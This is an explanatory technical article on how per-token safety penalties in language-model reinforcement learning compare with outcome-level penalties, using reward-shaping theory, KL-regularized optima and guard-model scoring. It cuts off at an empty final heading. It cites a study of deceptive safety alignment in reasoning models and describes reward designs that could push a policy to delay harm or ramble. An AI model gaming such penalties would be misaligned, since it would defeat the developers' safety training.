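# Per-token safety penalties in language model training and their effect on the optimal policy

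## What is a per-token safety penalty?

Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A per-token safety penalty subtracts from a model's reward during training for harmful content at each token or short stretch of text. With the simpler outcome-level penalty, a scorer rates the finished response for harm, and training subtracts a single amount from the reward. A developer might prefer the per-token penalty because it shows where a response went wrong. Whether it also changes the behaviour that training aims at depends on exactly what the developer penalizes.

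### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Both kinds of penalty belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Its best-known use with language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they have the language model answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on raw text. Lambert also lists fine-tuning on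 example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

In reinforcement learning, the model is treated as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The reward model's scores only approximate human judgement, so a policy trained hard to maximize them can produce text that scores well but serves people badly. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy, and penalize the trained policy for moving away from it. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. At each token, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability for that token to the reference policy's, where β sets the penalty's strength.

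Most experiments on this subject use one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the reward still to come, makes tokens more likely when they lead to more reward than predicted, and limits how much one update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the extra network and compares each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt.

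### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs states, actions and rewards. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines these for text generation. The state is the prompt plus every token generated so far. An action is the choice of one token from the vocabulary, and its only effect is to append that token to the text. The environment therefore adds no randomness, which makes text generation an unusually simple decision process. An episode starts with a prompt and ends when the policy produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

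Write x for the prompt, y for the finished response and T for the number of tokens in it. Let R(x,y) be the task reward, which covers everything the developer wants apart from safety. The harm scorer is whatever classifier, probe or judge model supplies the harm ratings (a probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity). It gives the finished response a score H(x,y), or gives each token t a score h_t. The price of one unit of harm is λ. Leaving aside the KL penalty, which is the same in both cases, an outcome-level penalty produces these rewards:

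$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t<T, \qquad r_T = R(x,y) - \lambda H(x,y)$$

A per-token penalty produces these:

$$r_t = -\lambda h_t \ \text{ for } t<T, \qquad r_T = R(x,y) - \lambda h_T$$

A response's total penalty is the sum of its per-token penalties, λ(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T). The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards minus the KL penalty, whether or not training reaches it.

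Suppose a user asks how to clean a stained bath and the model answers "Mix bleach and ammonia. Scrub well." The mixture gives off toxic gas. Count each word and full stop as a token, set λ to 1, and let the scorer rate harm as 0 or 1. The same answer can then incur quite different charges:

| Penalty | Mix | bleach | and | ammonia | . | Scrub | well | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
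| Outcome-level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Per-token, charging the score of the text so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Per-token, charging only a change in that score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both per-token rules impose a penalty at "ammonia", where the advice becomes dangerous. If a rule penalizes only the change in the score, the total penalty is the same as the outcome-level penalty but comes earlier. Penalizing the running score adds three more units for the harmless words about scrubbing, only because they come after the harm.

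### Token, sentence and response density

A reward's density is how often it is given. Per-token penalties are the densest, a single penalty on the finished response is the sparsest, and sentence-level penalties fall in between. Wu and colleagues used several densities at once when they trained a model to answer long questions. They rated answer quality rather than harm, marking irrelevance by sub-sentence, factual errors by sentence, and missing information on the whole response. They chose these units because annotators seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence or sub-sentence contained one.

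The same researchers also ran an experiment on toxic language, which counts as a harm in the sense used here. After each sentence, they scored the text with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and gave the model a reward equal to the score before the sentence minus the score after it. A sentence that made the text more toxic therefore received a negative reward, and one that made it less toxic received a positive reward. This is the change rule from the bath example applied once per sentence, with the sign reversed because it gives a reward rather than a penalty. Responses were at most 48 tokens long, so a typical one could receive only a few of these rewards.

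A dense reward is different from a dense training signal, because training updates the probability of every token even when the only reward comes at the end. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO with an outcome reward gives every step of a response the same advantage, the number that determines how strongly training pushes a token's probability up or down. "Mix" and "ammonia" are therefore penalised equally. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for mathematical reasoning in which a process reward model scores each step and supplies a reward at the end of it. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after that token, so the reward for a bad step doesn't count against tokens written after it.

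The scorer and the reward can also work at different levels of detail. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a judge that reads a model's written reasoning sentence by sentence to find the first sentence that shows awareness of a safety problem. The earlier that sentence comes, the higher the reward. This is still an outcome-level signal, because training receives one number for the whole response.

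The KL penalty is the opposite case. In the PPO setup that *DeepSeekMath* describes, it is part of the reward at every token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) shows that these per-token terms sum to the log-ratio of the trained and reference policies' probabilities for the entire response. A penalty applied at every token can therefore still measure a property of the whole response.

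### Where the token scores come from

Most safety datasets label whole responses as safe or unsafe, but a per-token penalty needs labels for individual tokens. The best-documented method for producing them comes from work on guard models, which are classifiers that monitor a response as it streams to the user so that an application can cut it off. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) derived token labels automatically for a guard model called Qwen3Guard-Stream. The procedure starts from a response already labeled "unsafe" or "controversial" (harmful or not depending on context).

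1. Cut the response after each token, which yields a series of prefixes.
2. Have several language models write multiple continuations of each prefix. A second classifier, which reads complete responses, judges every resulting text. The prefix passes this test if at least 85% of the texts come out unsafe or controversial.
3. Give each prefix that passed to a large language model acting as judge, with instructions to assess only the words on the page and not to guess what follows.
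4. Find the first token at which both tests say "unsafe". That token and every later one receive the label of the full response, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

The team chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot runs. The third step uses a judge because continuations alone can overstate the risk. Language models sometimes continue an innocent opening with something harmful, and the opening would then be wrongly counted as harmful. The judge therefore checks what the text already contains, rather than where it is likely to lead. Openings are often ambiguous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

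Because later tokens inherit the label, a score from such a guard rates all the text up to and including the current token, not what that token added. *PGuard* (2026) defines its scores the same way and allows the guard to skip tokens when scoring, on the grounds that risk usually shows across phrases or passages. "Per-token" in these systems refers only to how often the guard produces a score.

It is also unclear whether anyone can pin harm to a specific token. The Qwen Team found that human annotators agreed poorly on individual tokens, so for its test of detection speed it asked them to mark the earliest unsafe sentence instead. On 813 responses with consistent annotations, the guard's first flag fell inside the marked sentence about 86% of the time. This is good evidence for sentence-level accuracy, but it leaves the accuracy of individual token scores largely untested.

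For part of their training data, Lenin and colleagues instead generated responses in which they knew in advance where the harm began. They did this after finding that their first guard could do well by judging the prompt alone, because only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in its training data contained any safe text before the harm. When they tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. If a scorer with this flaw were used as a penalty, it would penalize a refusal from the first word because the question was dangerous. The generated data raised the guard's average F1 score, which reflects both missed harms and false alarms, from 72.8 to 83.6 across six benchmarks.

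Learning token scores directly from response-level labels takes less compute. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, Ant Group, 2026) argues that the Qwen procedure is compute-intensive because it samples and judges continuations for every prefix. The team's probe instead uses the hidden states that the language model already computes while generating text. Training gives more weight to tokens the probe already rates as risky, so that an "unsafe" label caused by a later passage has less effect on the scores of a safe opening.

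All of these guards are designed to monitor or interrupt text. To train a model with their scores, a developer also has to decide how to convert a running verdict into a penalty. The Qwen Team's own reinforcement learning experiment used the classifier for complete responses instead.

### Two different comparisons

Discussions of whether a safety penalty "changes the optimal policy" often confuse two questions. The first is whether subtracting a safety penalty from the task reward changes the optimal policy. The second is whether a per-token penalty leads to a different optimal policy than an outcome-level penalty for the same harm.

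A formula that Xiao and Zhu derive helps to separate them. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives a response the probability

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

Here π_ref is the reference policy, r(x,y) is the total reward of the response, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. The optimal policy shifts the reference policy's probabilities towards responses with more reward, and a smaller β allows a larger shift.

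Without a safety penalty, r is R. With an outcome-level penalty, r is R − λH, and the optimum moves, as intended, whenever possible responses to a prompt have different harm scores. In the bath example with β = 0.5, a total penalty of 1 on the dangerous answer cuts its odds against a harmless answer with the same task reward to about 14% of what they were.

With a per-token penalty, r is R minus the sum of the token penalties. If each token is penalized only for the change in the score, the bath answer's total penalty is again 1 and its odds fall by the same factor. If each token is penalized for the running score, the total is 5 and the odds fall to less than 0.005% of their original value. Whether the optimal policy is the same as under the outcome-level penalty doesn't depend on when the token penalties are applied, only on whether they add up to the same total, plus or minus an amount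 that is the same for every response to the prompt. A 1999 theorem on reward shaping (adding extra rewards to guide learning) describes one large family of penalties that meet this condition.

Part of the gap between 1 and 5 comes only from the scale of λ. Dividing λ by five for the per-token penalty would make it match the outcome-level penalty on this answer. But a harmful response with twenty flagged tokens would then receive a per-token penalty of 4, while its outcome-level penalty would still be 1, and no single per-token λ gives a match on both responses. An experiment that compares a per-token safety penalty with no penalty cannot detect this kind of difference. It needs an outcome-level penalty as its baseline, with the same scorer and a comparable overall strength. Even then, two trained models may behave differently because one run got closer to its optimum, rather than because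 the optima differ.

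## When does a per-token penalty leave the optimal policy unchanged?

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presents a theorem on reward shaping that identifies which extra rewards a developer can add to a task without changing the optimal policy. The theorem applies to text generation, where any per-token penalty meets its main requirement. Whether a penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged therefore depends almost entirely on a side condition about how episodes end.

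### The shaping theorem

A reward that arrives only at the end of a task gives a learner little guidance, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way. These extra rewards can teach the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a reward for contact with the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

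*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the developer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives a total of 1, so the rider gets the most reward by repeating the two steps forever and never reaching the goal.

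Ng and colleagues' solution is to charge for lost progress at the same rate as the reward for making it. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so γ = 1 means no discounting. If γ = 1 and the potential in the bicycle example rises by 3 with each position, a step forward still earns 2 but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 in total, the same as before the developer added anything.

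The theorem states that a policy is optimal for the shaped reward r + F exactly when it is optimal for r alone, whatever numbers the developer chose for Φ. To prove it, follow one episode through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and add up the extra rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

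Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ is set before it acts. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. All policies then gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

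Klassen's slides also give a proof that works state by state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. It also lowers the value of every policy in s by Φ(s), so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that even when a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a bad choice of potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the problem.

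### Are potentials the only safe choice?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other added reward may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the formal description of states, actions, transitions and rewards). If F is not a difference of potentials, then it changes the optimum for some environment and some task reward. A developer who knows the environment may be able to see that F does no harm there. For example, a bonus for a move that the environment never allows has no effect on any policy, even if no potential can produce that bonus.

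In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove the converse for a developer with partial knowledge of the transitions, such as knowing that a robot moves on a grid but not where the walls are. The original version assumes that the developer knows nothing about the transitions, so any state might lead to any other. Jenner and colleagues require only that, wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Their proof covers endless, discounted episodes and still applies only to an F that is safe with every task reward.

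In text generation, the developer knows the transitions completely, because writing a token only appends it to the text. The developer also usually has one particular task reward in mind. The general converse therefore doesn't settle whether a given safety penalty changes the optimal policy, and it is better to work that out directly.

### The end of the episode

Real episodes end after finitely many steps, so the term γ^N Φ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states, g₁ and g₂. Reaching g₁ earns nothing and reaching g₂ earns 100, so the agent should go to g₂. Suppose the potential is 1,000 at g₁, 10 at g₂ and 0 at the state before them. With the shaping reward included, entering g₁ earns 1,000γ and entering g₂ earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers g₁ for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

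Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The shaping reward on the last move then subtracts any positive potential the agent has built up, or adds back any negative potential. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward itself to zero on the last move, but this doesn't work because the same imbalance can occur in the potentials one step earlier.

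Without discounting, the terminal potential can be any constant, not just zero. The goal in Klassen's bicycle example has a potential of 9, which is harmless because every episode ends there. With discounting, a nonzero constant c contributes γ^N c, which depends on the episode's length N, so only a terminal potential of zero is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

The agent receives the offsetting reward at the end of an episode even when the episode ends badly. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes an agent that has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations, where breaking one ends the episode. The automatically computed potentials are negative during the task and zero at the end, so the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. This doesn't favor breaking one, because the agent gets the same shaping reward for ending the episode successfully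 from the same state. If bad endings had a lower potential than good ones, the optimal policy would no longer be guaranteed to stay the same.

A per-token penalty that leaves the optimal policy for the task reward unchanged can't make that policy safer. In the earlier example, the answer "Mix bleach and ammonia. Scrub well." gets a penalty of 1 at "ammonia". If a developer adds this penalty to the task reward as shaping and meets the end condition, the final full stop must add the 1 back. The total penalty is then zero, so the dangerous answer earns the same total reward as it would with no penalty.

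The end condition is much more useful when the starting point already includes an outcome-level penalty. Let S_t be the harm score of the text after t tokens, with S₀ the score of the prompt and S_T = H(x,y) the score of the finished response. Start from the reward R − λH on the last token, and add shaping with Φ(s_t) = −λS_t for unfinished text and zero at the end. With γ = 1, the rewards become

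$$r_t = -\lambda(S_t-S_{t-1}) \ \text{ for } t<T, \qquad r_T = R - \lambda(S_T - S_{T-1})$$

The refund of λS_{T−1} on the last token cancels most or all of the outcome-level penalty, leaving a penalty on the change in the score. This is the change rule from the bath example. The change rule is therefore an outcome-level penalty with valid shaping added, and it has the same optimal policy as the outcome-level penalty alone. The toxicity reward that Wu and colleagues gave after each sentence has the same structure, so without discounting it has the same optimum as a single reward for low toxicity in the finished text.

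### In text, every penalty is a difference of potentials

In most environments, requiring F to be a difference of potentials excludes many penalties. For example, suppose a robot can reach the same square by two routes. If the penalties add up to more on one route than on the other, the total depends on the route as well as the square, so no potential can reproduce them.

Text has no such squares. Only one sequence of tokens leads to the prefix "Mix bleach and", because the state *is* the sequence of tokens. Take any per-token penalty at all, with token scores h₁, h₂, and so on, and define

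$$\Phi(s_t) = -\lambda(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_t)$$

With γ = 1, the difference Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_{t−1}) equals the penalty, −λh_t. Every per-token penalty on text therefore has the form the theorem requires, including penalties that obviously change the best response, so whether the theorem applies depends on the end condition. The potential of a finished response is minus its total penalty, and the theorem applies only if that total is zero, or at least the same for every response to the prompt.

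Jenner and colleagues discuss a graph with the same property in an appendix. At most one path connects any two states, so any two finite paths with the same start and end are the same path and earn the same reward. Every reward function on the graph therefore passes their test for finite paths, yet most would still change the optimal policy. They conclude that the finite test can be unhelpful.

Some descriptions of text generation send every finished response to a single shared end state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) does this, with an end state that gives no further reward. Paths then meet only at the end state, which does not determine the penalty so far. A penalty is still pure shaping only if all the paths that meet there have the same total penalty.

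Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, give an example of how much the end condition matters, though for length rather than harm. Their model estimates at every token how much text is still to come, on a scale from −1 (a long continuation) to 0 (the end). It learns this from a small constant penalty per token. If a developer adds that penalty to the reward, longer responses receive a larger total penalty, and the optimal policy shifts towards shorter ones. If the developer instead uses the model's estimate as a potential, set to zero at the end marker, tokens that bring the end closer still receive more reward than tokens that delay it, but the total no longer depends on length. Zhang and colleagues derived this without training a policy with either reward.

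### The optimum with a KL penalty

The shaping theorem applies to policies that maximize reward alone. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the distribution over responses given by Xiao and Zhu's formula, which a short derivation confirms.

Let D(y) = h₁ + … + h_T be the sum of a response's token scores, so that its total penalty is λD(y). For an outcome-level penalty, D is simply H. For a given prompt x, training aims to maximize

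$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[R(x,y)-\lambda D(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The candidate is the policy from that formula, with R − λD as the total reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda D(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and substituting for R − λD turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

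The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. A model that writes token by token can in principle reach it, because any distribution over finished responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities.

The individual penalties h_t appear in this formula only through their sum. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, give the corresponding formula for a single token, which shows why timing drops out:

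$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

V* is the value of a prefix under the optimal policy, counting future rewards and the KL penalty. If no later words can undo the harm of the token "ammonia" in the bath answer, the change rule gives that token a penalty of 1 immediately and adds nothing later. An outcome-level penalty adds nothing at the token itself but lowers V* after it by 1, because every continuation will end with that penalty. The right-hand side is the same in both cases, so the optimal policy avoids "ammonia" to the same degree.

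### Equal totals and equal winners

Suppose two penalties have totals P₁(y) and P₂(y), with the same task reward, reference policy and β. Dividing one optimal policy by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi_1^*(y|x)}{\pi_2^*(y|x)}=\frac{Z_2(x)}{Z_1(x)}\exp\left(\frac{P_2(y)-P_1(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policies are identical exactly when this ratio is 1 for every response the reference policy can produce. That requires P₂(y) − P₁(y) to be the same for all of those responses to a given prompt. The difference can vary between prompts, so a penalty for a dangerous question doesn't change the optimal policy if it is the same whatever the model answers.

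If a developer wants only the single highest-scoring response and uses no KL penalty, a much weaker condition is enough, which is that the same response scores highest under both penalties. Suppose the question about the stained bath has only three possible responses. A safe answer and the dangerous answer each have a task reward of 1, and a refusal has a task reward of 0. The reference policy gives each of the three a probability of one third, and β is 0.5.

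| Total penalties (safe, refusal, dangerous) | Safe answer | Refusal | Dangerous answer | Top-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 46.8% | 6.3% | 46.8% | tie |
| 0, 0, 1 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | safe answer |
| 3, 3, 4 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | safe answer |
| 0, 0, 5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.004% | safe answer |

Adding 3 to every answer's total penalty doesn't change the optimal policy. If only the dangerous answer's total rises, from 1 to 5, the same answer still ranks first, but the probability of the dangerous answer falls from more than one in ten to about one in 25,000. The refusal's penalty stays at zero, but the refusal becomes slightly more likely because it and the third answer share the lost probability in proportion to their existing probabilities.

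Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this contrast. They compare ordinary optimal policies with policies that also earn an entropy bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The entropy-regularized policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and one other kind of change, which affects only impossible transitions in a deterministic environment such as text generation. The set of ordinary optimal policies stays the same under many more changes to the reward, as long as the same actions remain best. They assume endless episodes and discounted rewards, but the contrast carries over to training with a KL penalty, because that penalty is an entropy bonus plus a fixed reward for tokens that are likely under the reference policy.

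Under Ng and colleagues' theorem, a developer can also multiply all rewards by a positive number without changing the optimal policies. This no longer holds with a KL penalty, because doubling both R and λ has the same effect as halving β, which moves the optimal policy further from the reference.

Small mismatches between two penalties can also have a large effect on the optimal policy. If the difference between the penalties' totals varies by at most Δ across the responses to a prompt, switching penalties changes the optimal odds between any two responses by at most a factor of exp(Δ/β). With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the odds can change by a factor of up to about 7.

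He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove that the policy gradient for any set of token rewards (the average direction in which training should change the model) can be estimated without bias from response totals alone. This works because rewards received before a token don't depend on which token the model picks next, so their contribution averages out to zero. Two penalties with equal totals therefore push the model in the same direction on average. However, each update uses a limited number of samples, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the updates are equally noisy. Dense penalties could therefore speed up learning even when they don't change its goal.

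### Equivalent token rewards

Rafailov and colleagues arrived at the same structure while studying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. They call two token-level reward functions equivalent if they differ by Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) for some potential Φ, and cite Ng and colleagues for the fact that equivalent rewards share an optimal policy.

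The definition places no condition on the end of the response, so on its own it would make all token rewards on text equivalent, since the difference between any two is a difference of potentials. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem avoids this by requiring the value of finished responses to be zero. Under that condition, they show that every token reward is equivalent to one of the form β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), and that both predict the same human preferences between responses.

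In the standard model of preferences, the probability that people prefer one response over another depends only on the difference between the two sums of token rewards. Adding the same amount to the sum for every response to a prompt doesn't change this probability. Comparisons of whole responses can therefore show how harmful people find each response, up to such a constant, but they can't show which token should carry the penalty. Many token-level penalties fit the same data equally well, and they all have the same optimal policy.

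A model trained only on whole responses therefore also has an implied reward for each token. Rafailov and colleagues examined these rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one example, they altered a correct summary of a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implied rewards differed at the altered words and stayed similar elsewhere. This was a qualitative check of factual accuracy, so it provides little evidence about whether such rewards would show which parts of a response are harmful.

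### The KL penalty is itself a dense penalty

The KL penalty is a familiar dense penalty that does change the optimal policy. It moves the optimum from whichever response has the highest R − λD to the policy π*. Rafailov and colleagues split the log-ratio at each token into two parts. The part with π_ref works like an ordinary per-token reward and sums to β log π_ref(y|x), which varies between responses, so it can't be pure shaping. The part with π provides the entropy bonus, which depends on the policy being trained and not just on the text, so no fixed potential could reproduce it.

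Suppose two responses have the same task reward and the same total harm penalty, but the reference policy is a thousand times more likely to write the first. The π_ref term gives the first response an advantage of β log 1000, or about 6.9β. Alone, this term would put all the probability on the first response, but the entropy bonus prevents that. With both terms, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of exactly a thousand to one.

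An experiment that compares safety penalties should therefore use the same β and reference policy throughout. Otherwise, the KL penalty could cause a difference that appears to come from the density of the safety penalty.

### Discounting

These results for text assume γ = 1, the usual choice for language models. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it in all of its language-model formulas. When γ is below 1, the timing of a penalty matters.

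A 500-token response might earn a task reward of 1 on its last token and contain a harmful passage at token 10 that incurs a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.99, the task reward discounted to the first token is 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.007. An outcome-level penalty on the last token shrinks by the same factor, so its size relative to the task reward stays the same. The change rule applies the penalty at token 10, where its discounted value is about 0.91. Relative to the task reward, this is about 138 times as large as the outcome-level penalty. If the passage appears at token 490, the ratio is only about 1.1, so the change rule creates an incentive to delay harm rather than avoid it.

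The original form of the theorem avoids this by requiring γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) rather than the plain difference, with the same γ as in the main objective and a potential of zero at the end. In the example, the penalty at each token becomes λ(γS_t − S_{t−1}) instead of λ(S_t − S_{t−1}), and the potentials cancel again. Zhang and colleagues list matching discount factors among the conditions for their own shaping proposal. Even then, the penalty preserves the optimum of a discounted objective, which itself favours short responses when the final reward is positive.

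Discounting can also enter through the training algorithm. PPO commonly compares actual with predicted reward using generalized advantage estimation, which has its own γ. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that this γ need not equal the one in the objective. If it is below 1, the updates give too little weight to penalties that come much later, so training can converge to a policy other than the formula's optimum.

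### Responses that hit the length limit

The end condition also applies to responses that reach the maximum length. Grześ notes that any state where training cuts off an episode counts as an end state, so its potential must also be zero.

Credit that looks like valid shaping can still change the optimal policy. Suppose a developer gives the model up to 3 points of credit as it writes safe text, then takes the credit back when the model produces the end marker. Finished responses get a total of zero, as they should. A response that runs into the length limit never produces the marker, so it can keep all 3 points. With β = 0.5, keeping them multiplies its odds relative to a finished response with the same task reward by e⁶, or about 400. The optimal policy therefore shifts toward rambling until the cut-off. To fix this, the developer has to take the credit back at the cut-off too.

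The change rule has a milder version of the problem. On a cut-off response, its penalties add up to the harm score of the text so far minus the score of the prompt. This matches an outcome-level penalty only if the developer also scores cut-off responses. If the outcome-level version skips them, harmful text that hits the limit is penalized only under the change rule, and the two optimal policies differ.

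### Scorers that change during training

The terms in the proof cancel only if each prefix has the same potential when the model enters it as when it leaves. Sources disagree about whether the guarantee holds if the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classical guarantee as one for fixed potentials. Zhang and colleagues warn that it no longer applies directly when the potential and the policy are trained together. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, cite a 2012 result that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, and rely on it to update theirs while training simulated robots.

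With a per-token penalty on text, the intermediate terms cancel if one version of the scorer rates every prefix of a response, even if a newer version rates the next batch. They don't cancel if the scorer changes partway through a response. A harm scorer supplies the potentials, and under the change rule its final score is also the penalty. Updating the scorer therefore changes which responses count as harmful, which changes the optimal policy just as the same update would under an outcome-level penalty.

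Training algorithms can also alter the rewards after the developer has set them. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, adds a reward equal to a change in potential with γ = 1. It then applies GRPO's group normalization and works with whole responses rather than exact steps. *TACO* therefore presents the theorem as an argument that the design is sound, and does not claim that it guarantees the optimal policy stays the same.

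## How does the rule for combining token scores change the best response?

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the token scores only through each response's total penalty. A harm scorer gives one score per token, so the developer has to choose a formula for combining them into a total. Different formulas can favor different responses, even with the same scorer.

### Five rules

As before, h_t is the score of token t, T the number of tokens and λ the price of harm.

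| Rule | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| Sum | λ(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) |
| Average | λ(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T)/T |
| Worst token | λ times the highest token score |
| First offence | λ if any token's score reaches a threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Change | λ(S_T − S_0), where S_t is the estimated harm of the text up to token t |

The same λ means different things in different rows, because the sum of 100 scores is 100 times their average. A developer can spread any of these totals over the response as the model writes it. Under the worst-token rule, for example, each token can incur a charge for the amount by which it raises the highest score so far. The rules differ in how the total responds to extra text:

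| Rule | Longer harmless answer | Bland text added to a harmful answer | More harm after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Costs more | Costs more | Costs as much as the first |
| Average | Little effect | Lowers the penalty | Raises the average, up to a ceiling |
| Worst token | Slightly more risk of a false alarm | No effect | Free, unless it scores higher |
| First offence | Slightly more risk of a false alarm | No effect | Free |
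| Change | No effect if the estimate stays level | No effect unless it lowers the estimate | Costs only what it adds to the estimate |

The sum penalizes length because scorers rarely give harmless text a score of exactly zero. If an ordinary token scores 0.02, each extra one adds 0.02λ to the penalty. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the opposite problem in simulated grid worlds, where a bonus that repeats at every step can favor longer episodes. A one-time bonus doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

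Under the worst-token and first-offence rules, length affects the penalty only through false alarms. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, independently of the others. A harmless answer of 100 tokens then has a 9.5% chance of being penalised, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a filter that flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. With independent errors, this would reduce the risk for the longer answer to about 0.1%. Real errors probably cluster, so the benefit would be smaller. The filter also misses a single harmful token if the tokens around it look safe.

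The change rule is the only one of the five that can cancel an earlier penalty in full. If the words "Mix bleach and ammonia" continue with "and you will release toxic gas, so never do it", a good scorer's estimate should fall again, and the change rule then cancels the penalty. The worst-token and first-offence rules keep the penalty. Cancelling it is right for a real correction but wrong for a disclaimer at the end of usable instructions, so the change rule relies on the scorer to distinguish the two.

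### Four responses to one prompt

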